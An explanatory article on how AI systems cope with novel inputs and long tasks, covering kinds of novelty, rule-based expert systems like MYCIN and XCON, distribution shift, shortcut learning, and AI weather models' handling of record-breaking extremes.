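# How AI systems handle new problems, unforeseen situations and long tasks

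## What makes a problem new to an AI system?

An AI system generalizes when it performs well on cases that were not among its training examples. Critics have long held that AI systems generalize poorly, failing when a problem differs from what their makers prepared them for or when a task needs many steps that depend on one another. How far this holds in 2026 depends partly on what "differs" means, because a problem can be new in several unrelated ways, and a system that handles one may fail at another.

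### Written rules and learned behaviour

A rule-based system decides by applying if-then rules that people wrote. A learned model gets its behaviour from examples. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the examples. Suppose a household wants a machine to sort its laundry. A rule-based version might contain the line "if the label says wool, use the cold-wash basket". A learned version would learn from thousands of photographs of garments, each paired with the basket a person chose for it, without anyone writing a rule about wool.

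Those photographs show one family's wardrobe, which might have many T-shirts and few jumpers. The training distribution is the population of examples that a model's training data comes from, including how often each kind occurs. If the family took its pictures in summer and runs the machine in winter, the result is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. An input is out-of-distribution when the training distribution does not contain it or makes it very unlikely. Trouble with such inputs is to be expected, because supervised learning (learning from examples with the right answers attached) assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) points out that supervised learning therefore does not necessarily favour strategies that work on data from other distributions.

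Most of the current argument concerns language models. These are neural networks (large webs of simple numerical units joined by weighted connections) trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning (training by reward), to write out long intermediate work before it answers. An agent is a model that acts repeatedly in an environment and receives the results. A model's harness is the software around it that provides inputs, tools and memory. The same model can fail at a task on its own but succeed in a harness that lets it keep notes or run code, so anyone describing what a system can do has to specify its harness.

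### Five kinds of novelty

A machine that has learned from photographs to sort laundry by colour and fabric can meet five kinds of new problem. A blue shirt that appears in none of the photographs is a new instance of a known kind, which ordinary training aims to handle. A red wool jumper is a new combination if the examples included red cotton and grey wool but no red wool, so the machine has to combine two familiar requirements. If it learned on baskets of ten garments and a hotel sends four hundred, only the size is new. If a family asks for piles by owner instead of by colour, the rule or goal is new, and most of the learned answers are wrong even though every garment is familiar. A heated vest with a battery in the lining is a new kind of item. The machine has no category for clothing that can catch fire, and it will probably file the vest under dark synthetics because its list of possible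 answers doesn't include "none of these".

Mathematics allows cleaner versions of some of these cases. To test a change of size, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, trained models to count the rectangles inside an octagon and then tested them on a twelve-sided figure. To test a new combination, they taught two skills separately, finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and factorizing polynomials, and then asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. A third set of problems looked familiar, but the practised method didn't work on them. For example, listing cases works for counting five-letter words, but counting words of any length *n* requires counting too many and subtracting the excess. Extra training of Qwen models, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, helped notably with size, only a little with combinations, and hardly at all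 where the problem needed a different strategy. Those models and their scores are now old, but the results show that training can fix one kind of failure and leave another untouched. The word-counting problems also fit poorly into the five kinds, because only the method they require is new.

SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, has given the most attention to new rules and unknown things. Its founding document, quoted in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), called situations novel when they "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about an agent's model of the external world". In a property-trading board game, that could be a third type of building besides houses and hotels, or a loaded dice, though the paper leaves open whether a loaded dice belongs to an unseen class of objects or is an odd member of a known one. *Characterizing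 Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) uses a finer scheme with eight levels, from objects and agents up to rules, goals and events, and notes that some novelties fit more than one. The vest also fits more than one category, since it could be called a new combination of a garment and a battery. Whether something is a new kind or a new combination depends on the parts a system has available to describe it.

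### What examples leave undecided

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (1998) starts from the pairs 2 and 2, 4 and 4, 6 and 6, 8 and 8, and asks what should go with 7. A person would say 7, but the rule "repeat even numbers and subtract one from odd numbers" fits all four pairs just as well and gives 6.

Marcus then tested whether a neural network with ten input units, ten output units and a layer of ten units between them could learn to copy ten-digit binary numbers, in which a final 0 marks an even number and a final 1 an odd one. The network learned to do this when he trained it on all 1,024 possible numbers, but when he trained it only on the even numbers, it did not copy odd ones correctly. Given ten ones, it returned nine ones followed by a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference.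 When he showed adults a five-digit version, they consistently matched 11111 with 11111.

Calling the network's answer a failure assumes that the human answer is the standard. The human answer is plain copying, *f*(*x*) = *x*. The network's answer is *g*(*x*), which equals *x* when *x* is even and *x* − 1 when it is odd. The two functions agree on all 512 even numbers and disagree on every odd one. Each of the 512 odd inputs could go with any of 1,024 outputs, so 1,024<sup>512</sup> different functions fit the training data perfectly. More even numbers could not help to choose among them. If anything, the data support the network's answer, since the last digit was never a 1, and Marcus grants that the network is not wrong in any absolute sense. The choice comes from the learner's bias, its tendency to favour some rules over others before it has seen any data. Every learner has such a bias,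 a point that the no-free-lunch theorem states in general mathematical form.

This network's bias follows from the way it learns. After each example, the training procedure changes a connection's weight by

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of the unit where the connection starts.

With even numbers, the last input unit always has activation 0. The updates to its connection weights are multiplied by that activation, so they are also 0, and the weights keep their random starting values. The weights that feed the last output unit change only in response to that unit's own error, and its target is always 0, so what the other nine output units learn about copying doesn't affect those weights. An ordinary processor's copy instruction will copy a 1 in the last place even if no 1 has ever appeared there, because its designers defined it for any contents.

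Marcus uses the term "training space" for the range of inputs his networks can handle. An input is inside this space if each of its feature values occurred in training, even if the combination did not. For a network trained on 101 and 011, the string 111 is inside, but a string with a 1 in a position that held only 0s in training is outside. Whether an input is inside also depends on the task. In another experiment, Marcus trained a network to copy odd and even numbers, then trained it to reverse strings using only even numbers. It failed to reverse odd numbers, whose last digit had appeared in the copying training but not in the reversing training.

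The 1998 argument covers networks in which each connection learns independently of the others. In his 2025 column *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus extends it to language models, arguing that neural networks of various kinds generalize within their training distribution and tend to break down outside it. This broader claim needs its own evidence. A modern language model applies the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about copying at one position is available at the others, and its training text contains many kinds of copying.

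### New to the system, or new to its makers

A final 1 was new to Marcus's network, but Marcus knew about it and had left it out on purpose. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines two kinds of generalization based on this difference. System-centric generalization is the ability to handle situations that the system itself has not met. Developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. The second definition is stricter and excludes some successes that count under the first. In the 1960s, for example, Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the sort found in intelligence tests. The program had no experience of any puzzle, but Evans did, so on Chollet's reading the developer solved the test.

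Chollet, then a researcher at Google, also grades generalization by how far it reaches. A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible position shows none, because no position is new to it. Local generalization handles new examples of a known task, such as unseen photographs for a program that separates cats from dogs. Broad generalization covers a whole field of related tasks, including situations the makers could not have foreseen. His examples are a car that drives itself anywhere and a robot that can walk into a random kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, before today's language models, Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalization, and that only humans, and possibly other intelligent species, had reached the extreme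 level. He also formally defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and designed the ARC puzzles to test it.

The developer-aware standard has become hard to apply because few outsiders know what a company's model was trained on. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested agents on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose goals the player must infer. Two of the models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were released after the games. The experimenters hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but a model might still recognize a game by its appearance or behaviour, so the paper treats its near-perfect scores as evidence about the public games only.

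A test is no longer new to an AI system if its questions, or close copies of them, are in the training data. This is called contamination, and developers can get much the same effect without any copies. The blogger shash42 argues in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that a company now needs only a description of the kind of question, since it can buy or generate matching training data. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) similarly concludes from the earlier ARC tests that even a carefully built, fixed set of questions can lose its value once developers target it with training data.

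### Between the examples and beyond them

People often say that learned models can interpolate but not extrapolate. With a single measurement, the distinction is clear. A model trained on garments weighing between 100 grams and 2 kilograms interpolates at 1 kilogram and extrapolates at 5. With many measurements, a model is usually said to interpolate when the new point lies inside the convex hull of the training points. For dots on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Formally, a new point *x* is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of the training points, *x* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*, where the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1.

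By that definition, modern models almost never interpolate, as *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed. A point falls outside the hull if some weighted sum of its measurements is larger than the same sum for every training point, and each added measurement allows more such sums. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already given the geometric reason, that the volume of a high-dimensional shape concentrates near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, the inner ball with nine-tenths of the radius holds 0.9<sup>100</sup> of the volume, or about 0.003%.

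Balestriero and his co-authors cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball of *d* dimensions. A new point almost certainly lands outside the hull of the training examples if there are far fewer than 2<sup>*d*/2</sup>/*d* of them, and almost certainly inside if there are far more. At 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion examples. Real pictures behave in much the same way. The team took the internal features that a standard image network computes for CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, and checked how many test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. The share was 92% with 10 of the network's 512 features, 21% with 20, and zero with 30. Networks still classify pictures outside the hull well, so being outside it cannot be what makes a model fail. Balestriero and colleagues call for a definition that tracks performance better.

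Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argued that the earlier paper had measured in the wrong space. He compressed the activity of small image classifiers and found that four or eight numbers per picture were enough to preserve their accuracy. In that compressed space, most test pictures did lie inside the hull of the training pictures. The earlier paper had already partly answered this objection by pointing out that compression can destroy the information about whether a point lies inside the hull. No corner of a many-dimensional cube lies inside the hull of the other corners, but common methods for flattening the corners into a two-dimensional plot make many of them look as if they do.

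The two sides disagree about which space to use, but agree that being inside or outside the hull predicts little. Bonnasse-Gahot found that when he kept sixteen numbers per picture, about half the test pictures fell outside the hull, and distance from the nearest training example predicted errors much better than whether a picture was inside or outside. Pictures close to a training example were usually classified correctly even if they were outside the hull, while those far from any example were at risk of error even if they were inside. His evidence comes from small networks and two sets of images, and nobody can easily measure the same distance for a language model, whose training text is vast and mostly private. Still, it supports treating novelty as a matter of degree, and shash42 wants people to use the word "generalization" the same way.

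### New tasks and long tasks

A task's length is separate from its novelty. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller. It takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves for *n* discs, so eight discs need 255. Solutions are widely available online, so the puzzle is a long but familiar task for a language model. Choosing the last digit of Marcus's odd numbers is a single decision, but a wholly new one. Marcus nonetheless cites reasoning models' trouble with Hanoi in 2025 as a breakdown beyond the training distribution, though he grants that many people also go wrong at eight discs. The human failures suggest another explanation, which is that a solver can know a procedure and still lose its place while carrying it out.

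A larger task is new to a system only if it is larger than the tasks the system trained on. Four hundred garments are new to a machine that learned on baskets of ten but routine to one that learned in a hotel, though both must make four hundred decisions. Experiments do not always separate a task's size from its novelty. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) studies longer tasks and new subject areas as separate problems, but one of its length tests increases both the amount of text and the number of items to find. The system trains on finding two items in texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and must then find eight in texts of 2 to 4 million. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) has separate tests for longer chains of known skills, for the same skill on differently distributed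 inputs, and for tasks that need skills the model never practised. Its models coped well when only the input distribution changed, though how much their training helped still depended on how hard the procedure was to carry out on the new inputs.

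## Why do rule-based systems fail on cases their authors did not foresee?

The laundry machine that puts wool in the cold-wash basket follows a rule that somebody wrote. Expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s held hundreds or thousands of such rules, which programmers mostly gathered from specialists in a single field. An expert system has a knowledge base, which contains the rules and the facts of the case, and an inference engine, a program that applies the rules to the facts.

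### A plant doctor with five rules

Suppose a garden centre installs a small expert system to advise customers about sick plants in pots. It has these rules:

1. If the leaves droop and the soil is dry, the plant has too little water.
2. If the leaves are yellow, the soil is wet and there is no record of pests, the plant has too much water.
3. If there is a record of pests, wash the leaves with soap.
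4. If the plant has too little water, water it today.
5. If the plant has too much water, leave it dry for two weeks.

The engine can work forward from the facts or backward from a possible conclusion. In forward chaining, a customer enters drooping leaves and dry soil, the engine adds "too little water" to the facts, and the new fact triggers the advice to water the plant today. In backward chaining, the engine decides whether to recommend watering by searching for a rule that ends in that advice. The rule requires "too little water", so the engine searches for a rule that concludes this, then prompts the customer for the condition of the leaves and soil.

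The rules handle that plant correctly. Another customer brings a plant with brown spots and moist soil. No rule applies, so the program gives no advice, and the customer can at least see that it has failed. A third customer brings a potted Japanese maple in October, with yellow leaves and wet soil. The program recommends two weeks without water, although the tree is only shedding its leaves for the winter. The program has no symbol for the season or the species, so the customer could not have entered them. She also cannot tell from the output that the advice is wrong.

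### MYCIN

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that used several hundred rules to advise doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. It worked mainly by backward chaining, prompting the doctor for the patient's symptoms and laboratory results.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with specialists on ten difficult meningitis cases, which a doctor unfamiliar with its methods had picked from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty members, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each chose a treatment for every case from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions judged these prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing that a program had written some of them. They found MYCIN's choices acceptable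 65% of the time, against an average of 55.5% for the faculty members and 30% for the student. MYCIN received only two more favourable ratings than the best faculty member (52 against 50, out of 80 each), so the trial is better evidence that it matched the specialists than that it beat them. All ten patients had the kind of illness that MYCIN's rules covered.

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, described how MYCIN failed outside that range. He reported that if a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that. MYCIN had symbols for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for illness or death. If a doctor entered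 a bacterium missing from its vocabulary, it returned only "unrecognized response".

McCarthy called such systems brittle, meaning they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not detect their own limitations. He granted that a doctor would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well. Still, MYCIN was not in routine use, and the experts he consulted disagreed about why. Some wanted a way to keep it up to date with new tests and drugs, while others thought it could not be used outside experiments because it could not detect when a case was beyond it.

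### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose among some 400 components for its VAX-11/780 computer, and their orders often left out necessary parts. The rule-based system XCON, originally called R1, checked each order, added what was missing and drew diagrams of where everything went. It used forward chaining. On every cycle, it found the rules whose conditions were met and applied one, preferring a rule for a special case to a more general one.

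John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University led the work. In *The Formative Years* (1981), he recounts that a prototype with 250 rules took about three months of one person's work and could configure simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, so special situations had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Six experts then checked its output on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC began using it regularly in January 1980.

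Between May and December of that year, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes were split fairly evenly among wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, wrong input and unfounded complaints. Only the first three are faults in the knowledge base, so such faults probably affected about a quarter of orders. People at DEC had expected the program to get at least 90% of orders right before long. McDermott said it fell short because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

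Some unforeseen problems had little to do with components. XCON had no facts about the customer's building, so it laid the cabinets out in a straight line as if the room were endlessly long, and it could not calculate the exact length of some cables. It also completed every incomplete order, as its designers had intended, until a plant manager explained that this made it less useful because his staff assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest. McDermott's team and DEC handled these problems mainly by adding rules, and by December 1980 XCON had about 850.

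XCON had 2,500 rules by the time of Stephen Polit's *R1 And Beyond* (1984). Polit, who worked at DEC, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC had set up a group of twelve people to run and extend XCON, and the engineers needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves. By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that the system performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. DEC was already writing a successor in a new language designed for easier maintenance.

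The expense may well have been worthwhile. A university lecture page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, credits XCON with processing 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95–98% accuracy, and saving $25 million a year, though it gives no source for these figures. But XCON coped with unforeseen orders because people wrote new rules after it got them wrong, so by Chollet's developer-aware standard, the developers did the generalizing.

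### Where the gaps come from

Experts cannot list everything they know. McDermott's experts "swore (falsely, it turned out)" that they had told him everything relevant to two parts of the configuration task. Much of their knowledge came out only when they saw the program make a mistake and explained what it should have done. Rare cases therefore tend to enter a knowledge base late, and adding each one takes up experts' time, which is expensive. Researchers call this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

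A program also needs a way to handle facts missing from its records. Under the closed-world assumption, it treats any statement it cannot find or derive as false. This works for a railway timetable, where a 3.15 train that isn't listed doesn't exist. But the plant doctor will have no record of pests if somebody searched the leaves and found none, or if nobody looked. XCON relied on a similar assumption about its rules. When no rule for a subtask applied, it treated the subtask as finished. This is correct if the rules are complete, but if one is missing, the program can move on with the work unfinished and give no warning.

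The frame problem concerns what stays the same after an action. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969, after trying to prove in formal logic that a person could reach someone by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. They wrote *result*(*p*, *a*, *s*) for the situation that follows when person *p* carries out action *a* in situation *s*. The trouble was that

*has*(*p*, telephone, *s*)

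does not imply

*has*(*p*, telephone, *result*(*p*, look up number, *s*)).

The logic allowed the telephone to vanish while its owner read the directory, so they had to add a premise that it didn't. With *n* actions and *m* facts that can change, a programmer might need *mn* such premises. A hundred actions and five hundred facts could require 50,000, almost all of them specifying that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

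MYCIN avoided this difficulty by not predicting what its treatments would do. McCarthy notes in *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of his 1984 lecture, that a doctor therefore could not ask the program what would happen if she gave a patient penicillin.

The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing everything that must be true for an action to work. McCarthy's example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. A programmer can go on adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another. The plant doctor's rule about yellow leaves needs an exception for trees in autumn, but even then it would misjudge a plant short of nitrogen.

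### Attempts at repair

Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that adding facts never invalidates a conclusion. But people who expect a boat to get across change their minds if they hear that an oar is broken. Non-monotonic logics let a program do the same by applying a default rule, such as "the boat will cross unless something on record prevents it", and withdrawing the conclusion if such a fact is added later. Another default, that facts persist unless an action changes them, addresses the frame problem.

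Making that second default precise turned out to be difficult. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed why with a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man. If the logic only keeps the number of exceptions to persistence as small as possible, it accepts the expected outcome, in which the man dies. It also accepts a version in which the gun somehow unloads itself during the wait and the man lives, since each version has one exception. Later methods avoided the mistake. Raymond Reiter's uses one statement for each fact:

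a fact holds after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it held before and the action does not make it false.

This removes the need for a separate premise for each fact that an action leaves unchanged, and many logicians came to regard the original frame problem as essentially solved. Progress on the qualification problem was more limited. Defaults let a program apply a rule without first checking every exception, but the program can withdraw a conclusion only if it has a symbol for what went wrong. Defaults would not help in the maple example as long as the customer has no way to enter the month.

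Another approach is to attach numbers to the rules. MYCIN used measures of uncertainty that, as McCarthy points out, were not probabilities, but a probability is the simplest illustration. Suppose that 90% of the plants with yellow leaves and wet soil that reach the garden centre have had too much water. A rule with that number attached allows for all the other causes without naming any of them. However, the number holds only for plants like the ones counted, and it would be badly wrong in a nursery full of maples in October, when their leaves turn yellow anyway. Probabilistic rules can therefore suffer from distribution shift, just as learned models do.

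In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to supply the missing symbols by writing down the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. Over the following decades, he and his staff entered millions of statements in a formal logical language. This addressed one of McCarthy's worries, that an ordinary if-then rule ties a fact to a single procedure. He had pointed out that someone who knows that colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, avoid one or explain one. Cyc's statements could serve several purposes, but the project did not produce a program with the common sense of an ordinary adult, and nobody knew how many more statements that would take.

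### What rules do well

A correct rule works on problems of any size. To move a stack of *n* discs in the Tower of Hanoi, a program can move the top *n* − 1 discs to the spare peg, move the largest disc to the destination peg, and then move the other *n* − 1 on top of it. The rule works for one disc, and if it works for *n* − 1 discs it also works for *n*, so it works for every stack. With twenty discs, the program makes 1,048,575 moves without an error. Planners, which take a formal description of a problem and search for a sequence of actions that solves it, can have similar guarantees.

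XCON also handled long tasks well in practical work. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible ways to continue at each, and the program completed them without having to undo any. DEC's experts thought it was likely to do better than the people who configured systems by hand, because people have lapses of attention. The faults that staff reported in 1980 came from its rules, its data and its input, and McDermott does not mention the number of steps as a cause.

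These guarantees apply only within the model that the rules describe. MYCIN applied its rules correctly when it recommended tetracycline for cholera, but the rules didn't account for the patient dying. Rules therefore work best where people have already decided which facts count, as in payroll and tax calculations. The large business software companies SAP and Oracle have built rule engines into their products for such work. Some developers also combine rules with learned models that can extract facts from a photograph or a letter.

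Law is also well suited to rule-based systems, since much of it already consists of written rules. In the 1980s, researchers translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into a logic program. But the Act requires applicants for naturalisation to be of good character, and a program can apply that condition only after an official has decided whether an applicant meets it.

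## What happens to learned models when the inputs change?

The garden centre's program had no rule for brown spots, so it gave no advice. A learned classifier would have named a disease anyway, because it can only choose from its list of diseases. Unless someone adds a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, the customer gets the same kind of answer whether or not the training photographs included anything like her plant.

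### Why low training error is not enough

Training usually searches for the model *f* with the lowest average error on *n* examples,

average error = (1/*n*) Σ loss(*f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*), *y<sub>i</sub>*),

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is the right answer for input *x<sub>i</sub>* and the loss is a number that grows with the size of the mistake. Suppose that 1% of a family's laundry photographs are dark, and that the sorting machine gets all of those wrong. They add only one percentage point to its error rate. In a dim basement, where every photograph is dark, the same machine gets everything wrong. If the training set had no dark photographs at all, mistakes on them would add nothing to the sum, and the training program would do nothing to correct them.

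When there are enough training examples and the set of possible models is not too rich, a low average error on those examples implies a low error on new ones, but only if the new ones come from the same distribution.

A model can also be right for a reason that holds only in its training data. Suppose the family usually photographs wool on a wooden floor and cotton on white tiles, so that the floor matches the fabric 95% of the time. A model that uses only the floor to identify the fabric is then 95% accurate. It would score about the same on a test made from the family's other photographs, so the test would not reveal the problem. In a house where the floor is unrelated to the fabric, its accuracy falls to 50%, which is no better than chance. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

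Minimizing the training error can make a model more likely to learn a shortcut. Suppose a second rule, based on the texture of the cloth, is right 90% of the time in both houses. Its training error is 10%, against 5% for the floor rule, so training selects the floor rule. Combining the two rules would not lower the training error if their errors are independent. The floor rule is right and the texture rule wrong in 9.5% of the training photographs, while the reverse is true in 4.5%, so following the floor rule whenever they disagree gives the lowest training error.

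Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a model trained on one distribution (the source) will perform well on another (the target). They proved that the target error is at most the source error, plus a distance between the two distributions, plus the error of the best joint model. Leaving out the corrections for limited samples,

ε<sub>T</sub>(*h*) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(*h*) + ½*d*<sub>HΔH</sub>(*D*<sub>S</sub>, *D*<sub>T</sub>) + λ.

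Here *h* is the trained model, and *H* is the set of models that training could have produced. The best joint model is the one in *H* with the smallest sum of source and target errors, and λ is that sum. The distance term ½*d* is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in *H*, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs.

If *H* contains only the floor rule and the texture rule, they disagree on 14% of photographs in the first house and 50% in the second, so ½*d* is 36 percentage points. The texture rule is the best joint model, so λ = 10% + 10% = 20%. The limit on the floor rule's error in the second house is therefore 5% + 36% + 20% = 61%, and its true error is 50%. The texture rule's limit is 66%, but its true error is only 10%. A model may therefore fail when the distance is large, but some models will still do well.

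A developer can estimate the distance from unlabelled photographs of the new house, but estimating λ requires the correct answers for that house, which the developer often doesn't have. λ can be large even when the distance is zero. If another family owns identical clothes but washes its wool warm, the photographs look the same but the old answers for wool are wrong.

### What image tests found

Image classifiers provided much of the early evidence on distribution shift. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could, yet classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the team had selected photographs, which unintentionally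 made the new distribution different from the original. They estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

WILDS, a set of ten benchmarks from 2021, tests models on changes in data that occur in practice. In one benchmark, a model checked images of tissue for tumours. Its accuracy averaged about 93% on images from the hospitals in its training data and 70% on images from a new hospital. Training methods designed to handle such changes mostly did no better than ordinary training.

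In the same year, John Miller and colleagues compared many models on many shifts and found a pattern they called "accuracy on the line". When each model's accuracy on shifted data is plotted against its accuracy on familiar data, the points often fall close to a straight line once the axes are rescaled. A developer could therefore improve performance under shift by building a better ordinary classifier, although accuracy usually remained lower on the shifted data. The pattern had exceptions, including some versions of the tumour task. A strong shortcut can reverse it, since a model that relied more heavily on the floor would do better in the first house and worse in the second.

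Some models pretrained on broad data handled changed inputs much better than their accuracy on ordinary test images would predict. In 2021 OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP and ResNet-101, an older network, both scored about 76% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On sketches of the same categories, CLIP scored 60% and ResNet-101 scored 25%. On photographs of household objects in odd positions and places, CLIP scored 72% and ResNet-101 scored 33%.

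Much of this improvement came from the breadth of the data. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues reported in 2025 that when they trained CLIP models only on natural photographs, without drawings and other renditions, a large part of the advantage on such renditions disappeared. Sketches were out-of-distribution for classifiers trained on ImageNet, but they are common on the internet. Broad pretraining is very useful in practice because it reduces the number of inputs that are new to a model, but the resulting improvement is weaker evidence that the model can handle inputs that are still new.

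### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather is a good test of how learned models handle unfamiliar inputs, because most AI weather models learn from the same public archive, ERA5, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model. A typical AI model takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input. Physics-based forecasts instead solve equations for the motion of the air, and those equations still apply to storms stronger than any on record.

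In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained five versions of the weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. One version learned from all the data. For another, they removed every moment when the air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Stronger hurricanes have lower pressure at the centre, so this removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. For the last two, they removed strong storms only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times from different random weights and tested all 25 models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

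The full and control versions forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. In the version trained without strong storms, the pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals, whereas a Category 5 storm in this archive has a pressure below 970. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. It forecast Hurricane Lee of 2023 as a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in its output indicated an error. It scored about as well as the full version on global weather and hurricane paths, so the usual average scores would not have revealed the failure.

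The versions trained without strong storms in a single ocean did much better there than the version trained without them anywhere. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong Pacific storms matched the full version. All the training sets included deep storms from cooler latitudes with similarly low pressures, but these were not enough to learn from. Those storms work differently, and their wind and pressure are less closely related. Of the five kinds of novelty, FourCastNet partly handled a new combination (a strong hurricane in a new ocean) but failed on a change of size (a hurricane stronger than any in its training data).

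A second experiment found the same mechanism behind a successful forecast. In April 2024, rain around Dubai reached 60 millimetres in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 in the training data for that area. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) trained GraphCast further on altered data, capping the rain from similar storms elsewhere at 30 millimetres but leaving Dubai's history unchanged. The model then forecast only slightly more than 30 millimetres for Dubai, although it still got the winds and pressures right. GraphCast had apparently learned to predict extreme rain in Dubai from heavier storms elsewhere.

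### Records and averages

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested GraphCast and two other AI models on heat, cold and wind that broke local records dating back to 1979. The AI models were generally more accurate than the European weather centre's main physics-based forecast on ordinary weather, but the physics-based forecast was more accurate on records at almost all forecast ranges. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were loosely capped. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

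Two groups disputed this in October 2026. The models in that test each gave a single forecast and were trained to minimize squared error, so their best answer was the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40 degrees, the best such forecast is 38. A check of only the days that reached 40 will find that forecast two degrees too low every time, even though no other single forecast would have had a lower expected squared error. The physics-based forecast simulated one possible future instead of averaging several, so it could reach the extremes more often.

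Forecasters can avoid this problem with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared AI and physics-based ensembles on heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. For DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9–17%. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the AI models still scored better on measures that also penalize false alarms.

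In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) found that four AI ensembles scored better than the physics-based one on heat and cold records, with more mixed results for wind. In forecasts made two days ahead, their error scores for heat beyond the old record were 18–34% lower. But about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on that measure came from giving fewer false alarms when no record fell. Three of the four AI systems generally lost their advantage at the heat-record boundary when the team checked the forecasts against a different estimate of the actual weather.

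These studies undermine the claim that AI models generally can't forecast weather more extreme than the local record, but they don't contradict the hurricane experiment. As Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, a new record in one place may resemble weather that a global model has learned from elsewhere, but Sun's team had removed the strong storms from the training data worldwide.

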